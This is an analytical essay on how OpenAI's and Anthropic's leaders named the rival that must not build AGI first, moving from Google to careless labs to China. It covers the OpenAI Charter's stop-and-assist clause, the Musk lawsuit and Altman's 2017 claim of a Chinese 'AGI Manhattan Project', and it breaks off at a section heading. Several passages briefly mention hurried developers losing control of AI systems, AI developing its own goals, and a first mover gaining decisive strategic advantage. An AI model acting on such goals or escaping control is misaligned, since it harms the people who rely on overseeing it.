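# Who must not build AGI first: how OpenAI's and Anthropic's feared rival changed from Google to careless labs to China

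## The argument that someone worse must not build AGI first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The companies OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build it, although their leaders have long warned that it could end in catastrophe. When critics ask why they build it at all, both companies give roughly the same answer, that someone will build AGI anyway and that someone could be worse. In 2015, OpenAI's founders feared that Google would be first. In 2021, Anthropic's founders worried about less careful developers. From 2024, the leaders of both companies wrote mainly about authoritarian states, above all China.

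### The companies and the terms

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, co-chaired by Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) reported $1 billion in pledges and cited its freedom from financial obligations as a reason to expect good conduct. It later took on investors and became a commercial company. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, grew out of DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, runs it. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), members of its founding team led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model, at OpenAI. All three are frontier labs, meaning they train some of the most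 capable models in existence.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out "scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably as developers add compute and data. Anthropic wrote that the compute going into the largest models was then growing about tenfold a year. So a lab that wanted to stay at the frontier had to keep finding money and chips, and chips were physical goods that governments could withhold from a rival.

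OpenAI and Anthropic define AGI differently. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic usually says "powerful AI", which *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies and the speed matter to the argument because they make an early lead look so valuable.

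A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of another, usually measured in months of progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes two measures of a lead. Calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. The two can differ because, in the paper's model, a follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month as the leader's methods spread. A lab or government that wants to know how long it can stop for safety work without losing its lead needs the catch-up time.

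### The premises

In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone will build AGI, whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. A particular rival would use AGI badly or build it unsafely.
4. We would do better.

The conclusion is that we should be at the front.

Anthropic's shortest version of the argument is in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* calls the company's position "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers less focused on safety. This version states premise 1 as a condition and omits premise 2.

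Without premise 1, there is a better option than racing, which is for nobody to build AGI until someone knows how to do it safely. Altman started from this premise in the May 2015 email to Musk that opens the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Amodei (2026) still judged a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But the premise becomes truer as more people act on it. Amodei concedes in the same essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

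The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make this point against governments that want to race. They set out the usual case as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing alone is worth 4 to a country, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0, so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3. The case therefore depends on the assumption that the other side is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think that an AGI race was under way in 2025, and they argue that one country's choice to race makes its opponent more likely to race too.

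Premise 2 makes the argument urgent, because if it is false, a careful lab can follow some months behind the leader and lose little. In its strongest form, the leader gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, examines a related economic claim by simulating a leader and a follower under widely varying assumptions. It describes two robust outcomes. The follower catches up if technology spreads or the leader cannot put new capital to use fast enough. If feedback passes a critical threshold, even a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance. This can happen without AI that improves itself, because deployment produces data that improve the product, and profits pay for infrastructure that the follower cannot match. Premise 2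 is therefore true under some conditions and false under others, so a lab that relies on it should explain why it expects the conditions that make it true.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on exercises about how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who believed the premise that AGI gives a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would cut short the government's normal procedures. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, treat an all-out race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming advantage, as itself a serious danger to American security.

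Anthropic's founding case relied less on premise 2, since a lab needs to come first only if its purpose is to stop someone else from getting there first. In 2023 Anthropic argued that many serious safety problems might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers need access to such models. That is a reason to be near the front even if somebody else is first. Amodei adds that competitors copy a lab's safer practices once those practices help it win recruits and customers, which he calls the "race to the top". He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says that it works to some extent from behind, though better from the lead.

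Premise 3 identifies the developer who must not build AGI first. Without that premise, the advice to compete reverses, as OpenAI accepted in its Charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. This would typically apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. The promise follows from premises 1 and 2 if the front-runner is trustworthy. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI was therefore to compete until it met a rival it could trust, but the Charter does not specify who would judge whether a rival was trustworthy.

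The last premise compares the speaker with a rival. A government can race out of self-interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish that view from the moral one, which holds that an actor should race only if its victory would be much better for the world. Companies that claim to act for humanity need the moral version, which is harder to establish. In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (Cold Takes, 2021), Holden Karnofsky, who later contributed to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, warned that people tend to be overconfident about which countries, organisations or people are the "good guys".

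OpenAI's staff came to doubt that premise 4 held for their chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), memos by employees including Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, listed alleged deceptions by Altman. Both men later left to found their own AI companies. Anyone who accepts the first three premises but distrusts the existing labs has a reason to start another lab, which then competes with the rest.

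The four premises do not quite establish the conclusion, which also requires that joining the race add less danger than winning it would remove. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it adds more, because hurried developers are more likely to lose control of their systems, and a state that expects to lose may start a war to stop the other side from finishing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) presents a formal model in which the prospect of a catastrophe that would strike every racer deters none of them.

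### Three kinds of fear

"Worse" can mean several things in premise 3, and the remedy depends on which one a lab has in mind.

The oldest fear in this history is concentrated power, where very few people decide what AI does, even if the technology works well. Founders who fear this have reason to spread AI widely. In 2015 OpenAI wanted AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. Altman (2026) returned to the fear that April in *Our principles*, contrasting a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with one in which power is decentralised among people. Euronews (2026) reported that Altman had also compared AGI to a "ring of power" that month and wanted nobody to have it.

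A careless developer may have good intentions and still release a system it cannot control, harming everyone, including itself. In 2023 Anthropic feared that competitive races could lead "corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems". The natural remedies are safety methods that other labs can adopt, rules that bind all labs, and more time. A country's lead over other countries helps little if the careless labs are its own.

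The fear of deliberate misuse is that a state will control AGI and use it to dominate others. In the common form of this fear, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, an authoritarian government uses a decisive advantage to rule the world permanently, abolishing free elections and entrenching totalitarian control. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei separates misuse by large actors from the risks of AI systems developing their own goals and of small groups using AI to make biological or cyber weapons. Against large actors, he wants export controls (the US rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and some other countries) and legal limits on AI-powered surveillance.

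*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the inference from "authoritarian" to "dangerous to us". A government can repress its own people without threatening anyone abroad, so what matters would be whether it is aggressive toward other countries. The objection applies to any argument that relies only on the form of government. It is weaker if AGI would make conquest easy, because a state that held back when conquest was hard might not hold back then.

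These remedies conflict. Publishing research weakens a monopolist but also equips careless developers and hostile states. Slowing down gives safety researchers time, but a country that does so may lose its lead. Karnofsky's 2021 essay sorts the disagreement into two frames. People in the "caution" frame focus on how AI gets built and want less haste and more cooperation between countries. People in the "competition" frame focus on who builds it and often want more speed and a more adversarial foreign policy. Karnofsky took both seriously but expected the competition frame to be overrated, partly because the actions it recommends are lucrative and exciting. Cold Takes also describes a way to combine the two. A country might hurry now to gain a lead large enough to let it take its time later, though this works only if it then does slow down.

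### The cases in time, and the evidence for them

The fears of Google, careless developers and China overlapped. China was part of OpenAI's argument early on. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". In January 2026, Anthropic was still concerned about less safety-focused developers, well after its chief executive had begun to write about authoritarian states.

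| Date | Event | Rival or danger in view |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI | Google |
| 2017 | Altman reportedly warns US officials of a Chinese AGI programme | China |
| 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter | A race without time for safety; concentrated power |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic | Less careful developers |
| 2023 | Anthropic publishes its core views | Racing "corporations or nations" |
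| 2024 | Altman and Amodei publish essays on AI and democracy | Authoritarian states, above all China |
| 2025 | Both labs send policy proposals to Washington | China |
| 2025–2026 | Anthropic acts against Chinese firms, considers Gulf investors and clashes with the Pentagon | Mainly authoritarian states |
| January 2026 | Anthropic publishes its constitution for Claude | Developers less focused on safety |
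| April 2026 | Altman publishes OpenAI's new principles | A few companies with superintelligence |
| November 2026 | Amodei proposes laws to slow frontier AI | Careless developers, malicious users and authoritarian states |

The founders' private emails are the best evidence of what they told one another. Altman's email of May 2015 names Google, whereas the public announcement that December names no rival. In November 2015 Musk asked for the announcement to give a figure well above $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and proposed the $1 billion that OpenAI then announced. But only a selection of the emails became public, through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's own blog posts, and each side had an interest in which ones were released.

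A pitch to officials is weaker evidence of what the speaker believes, because the speaker wants something from them. Kanchwala reports that intelligence agencies found no sign of the Chinese programme, and that one official called the claim a "sales pitch". Altman's claim is better evidence of what he expected to move the government than of what he thought about China. Lobbying documents have the same weakness, but they show what a lab uses the rival to justify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, for example, that OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that certain rules on using copyrighted material would hurt the country in its race with China.

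Essays give the fullest reasoning, though they are written with employees, customers and legislators in mind. Outsiders can check published promises against later conduct. Euronews pointed out in April 2026 that OpenAI's new principles no longer contained the stop-and-assist promise. In them, Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This does not commit the company to stop competing with anyone.

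## OpenAI against Google, 2015–2018

On 25 May 2015, about half a year before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, a court exhibit reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, also proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. In a February 2016 email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

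Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The jury rejected the claims on 18 May because Musk had filed them too late, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. But the testimony and exhibits added a good deal to what was known about the founders' fear of Google.

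Much of that fear centred on Demis Hassabis. Brockman testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis, and that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at one dinner was whether Hassabis was evil. This account comes from *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, Hayden Field's article for The Verge, as reposted by Digitpatrox. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Shivon Zilis, who worked with both Musk and OpenAI, urged Musk in February 2018 to find a way to "slow Demis down". Musk doubted he could.

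### What the founders feared about Google

Google did lead the field at the time. In pre-trial testimony reported by PC Gamer, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed that Google was by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015. Musk told the jury that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI and that "there was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On this view, it would be dangerous for any single firm to control AI, whoever ran it.

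Musk also objected to the profit motive. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports his testimony that AGI will be safe only if the people building it don't have to produce financial returns. He had written much the same into a draft of OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015, so the position predates the lawsuit.

The third fear concerned what Google's leaders believed. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk traced the whole story of OpenAI to an insult from Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who had called him a "specieist". Musk took the word to mean someone who cares more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI, and he inferred that Page would not mind much if AI replaced people. This is Musk's account of a private conversation. The evidence that the founders were right to fear Hassabis is even weaker, because they expressed alarm about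 him in their emails without giving reasons. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes Hassabis as more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries.

Whether OpenAI was a good response to Google depends on which of these fears was the main one. Being a nonprofit addresses the worry about profit, and having different leaders addresses the worry about Page and Hassabis. But if the danger is that any single organisation controls AGI, an OpenAI victory would be dangerous too.

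### A nonprofit, open research and a mission

Altman's first plan for governing the new lab, in June 2015, put five people in charge: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that required when it wasn't obvious. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their pay would not depend on what they built. By November the plan was a board of Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, with two outsiders to be added later. OpenAI would need the board's consent before releasing anything that might endanger humanity. Both plans weakened the profit motive but did little to prevent concentrated control, since a handful of people would still make the hardest decisions.

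OpenAI's remedy for that was openness. In March 2016 Brockman explained in answers drafted for Wired that if many AI agents had roughly equal abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check, and that giving research away would help produce that balance. But OpenAI's leaders had already agreed in private that they would not always give research away. In January 2016 Musk forwarded them a message warning that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. The sender's name is redacted in the published emails, but Digitpatrox identifies him as Hassabis, the man the founders feared. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they came closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it attracted recruits. Musk agreed. In his answers for Wired, Brockman also acknowledged that OpenAI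 might later hold back dangerous technology.

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, argued in an email to Musk that a lab too poor to compete with Google might make things worse by publishing its research, because Google could copy each advance at once and apply it on a larger scale. Open research would then strengthen the company that OpenAI existed to balance.

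OpenAI used pay as well as its mission to recruit researchers. On launch day, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise to ignore other offers. It still paid less than some rivals. In February 2016, Brockman noted that one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, mostly in stock. Musk answered that OpenAI should pay more, since otherwise DeepMind would win. Musk testified before the trial that hiring Sutskever from Google ended his friendship with Page.

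### The worry about Musk

In 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company because they needed far more money for computers. Musk proposed to appoint four of the first seven directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but expected the board to grow to about sixteen, reducing his share of the votes to a quarter.

On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, they wrote, but he had shown during the negotiation how much it mattered to him. They shared his concern that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why he cared so much about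 the title of chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough, and that they could leave or carry on with OpenAI as a nonprofit.

The letter applies the argument against Google to OpenAI itself. If nobody should control AGI alone, that includes people who mean well. Altman testified at the trial that the founders did not think any one person should control AGI "no matter how good their intents are", as Fortune (2026) reported. He also recalled that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died, Musk replied that perhaps it should pass to his children. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury in closing that the other founders had refused to give control to anyone, "especially Elon Musk", according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

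By 2026 each side had a reason to portray the other as seeking control, and SecurityWeek noted that both did. The 2017 letter is stronger evidence than the testimony because it predates the lawsuit. Its writers still had a personal stake, since they were negotiating over their own shares, and they admitted in the letter that the prospect of money had kept them from pressing the question of control sooner.

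### The Charter's promise to stop competing

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, and Altman sent him a draft of the Charter in April. Brockman had made part of the case for it in a January email to Musk, arguing that OpenAI should not risk destroying the world in a last-minute race and that it would not matter who won if everyone died. The Charter's stop-and-assist clause follows the same reasoning and commits OpenAI to help a trustworthy rival that gets close to AGI first.

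OpenAI wrote that the trigger "might be" better-than-even odds of success, so those odds are an example, not a threshold. The Charter does not specify who estimates the odds, or whether success means building AGI or building it safely. The words "before we do" are a bigger problem, because if two labs are level, each can say that the other is not ahead and that its own promise does not yet apply, even though the promise is most needed in a close race.

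The Charter does not define "value-aligned". In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend, but here the term describes an organisation. It could mean a project that accepts the Charter's principles, including the one against unduly concentrating power, or any project with decent intentions and a serious safety team. In 2018 the founders would probably have thought Google failed the stricter test. DeepMind might have passed the looser one, given that Hassabis had been warning OpenAI about safety two years earlier.

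The Charter also does not specify whether assisting means lending researchers, handing over computers or closing down OpenAI's own training runs. In March 2019, when OpenAI created a company with capped profits, Altman drafted a more specific post, which said that OpenAI was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors received less or nothing. Investors and employees were to sign agreements putting the Charter ahead of their financial stake. These agreements would have made it harder for them to object if OpenAI yielded to another organisation, but gave outsiders no way to force it to do so.

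Such a promise is reasonable when the rival is a company. The Charter says OpenAI's mission is also fulfilled if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI, so OpenAI need not lose if another careful company succeeds. Yielding would end the race, which was the danger the clause addressed, and would add people to work on the leading project's safety problems. Two companies under the same legal system can also sign a contract, inspect each other's work and sue if one cheats.

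Little of this carries over to a hostile state. If the fear is that a government will use AGI to dominate other countries, competent safety work does not make its project acceptable. A system that reliably obeys such a government could be more dangerous than one that fails. The state cannot count as value-aligned, so the clause never applies to it. That leaves the Charter's commitment to stay at the cutting edge, with no provision for stopping. Musk and Brockman had discussed China's interest in OpenAI's work by July 2017, but the clause does not cover that case. Even if a foreign government seemed trustworthy, a company could hardly enforce an agreement with it, and the company's own government might forbid the help. Companies in one country could still use the clause to pool their efforts against a foreign rival, but they would then be using it to compete in a larger race.

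OpenAI does not appear ever to have invoked the clause, but it did cite it as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome, and describes it as a clause about helping other organisations to advance safety instead of racing with them late in AGI development. This description omits the condition that the other organisation be value-aligned.

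Altman's April 2026 principles omit the promise, which Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, OpenAI did not announce a repeal, and its website still carried the Charter in June 2026. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay arguing that Anthropic is the kind of project the clause describes and that OpenAI should yield to it. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic is not value-aligned, or not closer to AGI.

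### A counterweight or another racer

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for Musk that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead, SecurityWeek reported. If he is right, a second lab cannot balance the first for long, and power ends up concentrated whichever lab wins. If followers can catch up, a second lab does restrain the first, but then beating Google was less urgent. The founders' argument is strongest if the winner gives its power away. The nonprofit was meant to do that, which is why the dispute over Musk's control mattered so much.

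Competing with Google changed what OpenAI wanted. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI teams, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, the best results in the field every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. A lab that only wanted to keep Google in check would not need an overwhelming advantage. By March 2019 Altman was explaining in a draft post that OpenAI needed many billions of dollars and had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit. To pay for keeping up, OpenAI first loosened its nonprofit structure, which was meant to guard against the profit motive.

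Google was already spending heavily and Facebook was bidding for the same researchers, so it would be too much to say that OpenAI started the race. But OpenAI added a well-funded competitor whose declared aim was AGI, and DeepMind's reported counteroffers suggest that Google's side saw it as a competitor from the first day.

OpenAI did help to end the dominance by one company that Nadella described. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* pointed out that Altman's principles from April of that year instead offered wide access to AGI as the alternative to concentrated power, which lets OpenAI remain a central provider while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. A market with several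 labs is less concentrated than one with Google alone, but still far from the broad distribution that OpenAI promised in 2015.

According to Digitpatrox, Musk wrote late in 2018 that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as an effective counterweight to DeepMind and would try to build one through Tesla. He later founded xAI, a for-profit company that competes with OpenAI and DeepMind.

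## China in OpenAI's arguments before 2024

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in April 2026 that Altman told American intelligence officials in the summer of 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep pace. At the time, OpenAI's founders were still writing to one another about competition from Google and DeepMind. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic made China their main public argument about seven years later.

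### The "AGI Manhattan Project"

*OpenAI #16*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the New Yorker's account of the meetings. When the officials asked for evidence, Altman replied, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several later meetings. He also promised to send proof to one official but never did.

Kanchwala reports that intelligence agencies found no sign of the programme Altman described. One official dismissed the claim as a "sales pitch", which Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, takes to mean that Altman made it up. But the official may have meant only that Altman was exaggerating a rumour he had heard.

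Zvi quotes Altman as responding that he does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way. This leaves open that he said something milder, and it includes none of the evidence he had promised. Zvi thinks the claim was false however Altman phrased it.

Later writing on China gives the claim little support. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argued that Chinese AI strategy put long-term development goals first, while Silicon Valley pursued superintelligence. If China was not racing to AGI in 2025, a crash programme eight years earlier seems unlikely. But China's strategy could have changed in that time, so the officials' own inquiry is better evidence.

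China was nevertheless a real concern inside OpenAI. In July 2017 Musk and Brockman discussed China's interest in the lab's work in private emails, where they weren't trying to persuade an official. But a government's interest in a company's research doesn't show that the government has started a Manhattan Project. OpenAI also had a pressing reason to approach governments that summer, because its founders wanted far more computing power than their donations could buy.

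Altman had used the same comparison in his May 2015 email to Musk, where the "Manhattan Project for AI" was the lab he wanted to start. Two years later, he said that China had such a project and that OpenAI needed money to match it. Kanchwala says Altman adjusted the comparison to his listeners. With officials he stressed urgency and national competition, and with people worried about safety he stressed the dangers of AGI and the need for careful, internationally coordinated development. The history of the bomb can support either message, because physicists raced to finish it before Nazi Germany could, and governments have tried to control the spread of nuclear weapons ever since.

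### The countries plan

OpenAI's leaders also discussed a scheme in 2017 that would have raised money from China. Page Hedley, the company's policy and ethics adviser, had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race, including an international body for countries or labs to cooperate on safety. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, Brockman then proposed that OpenAI instead make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by getting them to bid for its technology. Staff came to call this the "countries plan". Hedley understood Brockman to be arguing that the approach had worked for nuclear weapons, so it might work for AI.

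Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told the New Yorker that Brockman's goal was to set up a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation had to fund OpenAI. Each government would be better off if none paid, but one that refused while its rivals paid would risk facing them without the technology, so all would pay. Clark said the plan "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

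People who argue for building AGI first usually assume that countries are already racing, and argue about who should win. Under the countries plan, OpenAI would have started the race itself and collected money from every country in it. The plan is also hard to reconcile with what Altman was telling intelligence officials, because if a Chinese AGI programme was so dangerous that the United States had to spend billions to match it, OpenAI should not have considered China as a customer.

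Hedley objected that the company was talking about perhaps the most destructive technology ever invented and asking what would happen "if we sold it to Putin". A junior researcher who heard the plan at a company meeting thought it was insane. Executives still discussed it with at least one potential donor, and they dropped it only after several employees talked about quitting. According to the New Yorker passage that Zvi quotes, the plan ended "later that month", but Landymore writes that it lasted for months. Hedley thought Altman always gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the chance of starting a war between great powers.

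OpenAI calls this description "ridiculous" and says that people discussed, at a high level, what frameworks might encourage cooperation between nations. Brockman says that he was not serious. In a radio interview about their article, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz recalled another defence, that OpenAI had been talking about giving the technology to other countries, not selling it. These answers do not fit together well. If Brockman was not serious, there was no need to defend the idea as a framework for cooperation, and giving AGI to several governments would itself be a substantial proposal.

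Clark now heads policy at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, so he has some interest in how the story makes OpenAI look. But the New Yorker also relied on several other people involved and on documents from the time. The documents indicate that executives grew more excited about the idea as they discussed it. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI's leaders seriously considered the plan for at least some weeks. Nobody has shown that they made an offer to China or Russia.

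### The Senate and Beijing, 2023

By the spring of 2023, Altman was asking governments to regulate AI. On 16 May he told a US Senate subcommittee that powerful AI must be developed with democratic values in mind and that "this means that U.S. leadership is critical" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He did not say in that statement whose leadership would be worse, but he did in a 2024 op-ed.

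Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside Altman, pointed out that Altman had not yet told the senators his worst fear. Altman answered that he most feared that "the field, the technology, the industry" would cause significant harm to the world. The danger he described came from AI companies, including his own, and his proposals were aimed at them. He suggested that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether an agency should be able to revoke a licence, and Altman said it clearly should. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, saw no need for a new agency.

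Senators raised the subject of China themselves. CBS News reported that Chris Coons worried about Chinese models promoting a pro-China "point of view" and wanted AI that would promote open markets and open societies. Graham got Altman to confirm that China was doing AI research, then suggested that no world organisation would get AI regulation right without dealing with China. Altman replied that a world organisation might not be necessary, but that some standard or set of controls had to have global effect; he did not argue that regulation would let China win.

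He had given a fuller answer to Senator Richard Durbin, who asked how an American agency could deal with AI from abroad. Altman thought that the United States should lead and act first, but that only something global would be effective. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent. He admitted that the idea sounded naive but argued that it could work, because training these models takes advanced chips, few competitive chips exist, and the United States has power over the companies in the supply chain. The United States would set standards that other countries would then need to take part in. This plan relied on American leverage, and Chinese officials might not have seen it as cooperation.

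Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), does not name China. He notes that "we are not alone in developing this technology" and concludes that policymakers should consider how to apply licensing globally and cooperate internationally on safety. The same fact could have been used to argue against regulation, on the grounds that rules at home would hand the lead to developers elsewhere.

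In June 2023 Altman addressed an AI conference in Beijing and called for cooperation with Chinese researchers on safety. This was consistent with what he had told the Senate, because safety standards can hardly be global if Chinese developers ignore them. But he had also asked the senators to preserve America's lead, and the two aims are compatible only if researchers can share safety methods without helping a competitor catch up, which is not always possible. Altman describes training GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, on people's feedback as a way to make its answers both safer and more useful, so a Chinese lab that learned to do this better would also have a better product.

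Altman's public requests for regulation are uncertain evidence of what OpenAI wanted. According to Zvi's summary of the New Yorker article, the company quietly lobbied against bills that largely matched those requests.

### Different rivals for different listeners

Marantz told WNYC Studios that Altman's comparisons with the Manhattan Project needed a counterpart to the Nazis, which was "either China in a national security context" or Google in a corporate one. Google's size and profit motive made it suitable for the role, and Farrow added that the contrast with Google helped OpenAI to recruit. The choice of rival fit the audience, since an intelligence official could do little about Google and a researcher with a job offer from Google had no particular reason to think about China.

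| When | Audience | What Altman told them | What he wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk | Someone other than Google should build AI first | Backing for a new lab |
| From 2015 | AI researchers | OpenAI was a nonprofit that put safety first | Recruits, often for less than Google paid |
| 2017 | US intelligence officials | China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in public funding |
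| May 2023 | US senators | The AI industry could do great harm, and US leadership was critical | Licensing, testing and controls with global effect |
| June 2023 | An AI conference in Beijing | Safety called for work across borders | Cooperation from Chinese researchers |

The Senate hearing does not quite fit Marantz's rule. Graham brought up both China and military drones, so a warning about a Chinese AGI programme would have been well received, but Altman gave none in those exchanges. What he was asking for explains his choice of rival at least as well as his audience does. He wanted public money to keep up with a rival in 2017, but in 2023 he had Microsoft's money and wanted a licensing system, and the dangers of the technology were a better argument for that than the dangers of China.

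Someone who fears both Google and China can, without being dishonest, talk to each listener about the one that the listener can do something about. Altman also mentioned China in a different context. Occupy SF's *OPEN AI’S PITCH TO TRUMP*, a reposted article, quotes a remark from OpenAI's early days in which he asked how anyone could decide whether a sole owner of AI should be Google, the US government, the Chinese government or ISIS. In that remark, he treated sole ownership by anyone as the danger, and the American government was as much a concern as the Chinese one. By 2017 he was asking the American government to pay for OpenAI's side of a race.

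The more serious problem is that he gave his audiences conflicting advice. Officials who believed in the Chinese programme would have had good reason to fund a race, while he told people worried about safety that countries should coordinate and be careful. A government can try to both race and coordinate, but each makes the other harder.

This does not prove that Altman's worry about China was insincere. Farrow, who interviewed him repeatedly, came away thinking that he "often believes what he is saying in the moment" and tends to want whatever the person he is talking to wants. If so, Altman may have meant the warning when he gave it, but it would still have been unreliable evidence of what China was doing. NonZero Newsletter, which comments on Silicon Valley's attitudes to China, judges his hawkishness to be more opportunistic than Amodei's. That is one commentator's impression of their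 motives, and the 2017 meetings are consistent with it but do not prove it.

Altman had told the intelligence officials about a particular programme, so they could check his claim without settling the question of motive. They looked for the programme and did not find it. From 2024, both labs came to rely on the broader claim that China might overtake the United States in AI, which is much harder to check in this way.

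## Anthropic against less careful developers, 2021–2026

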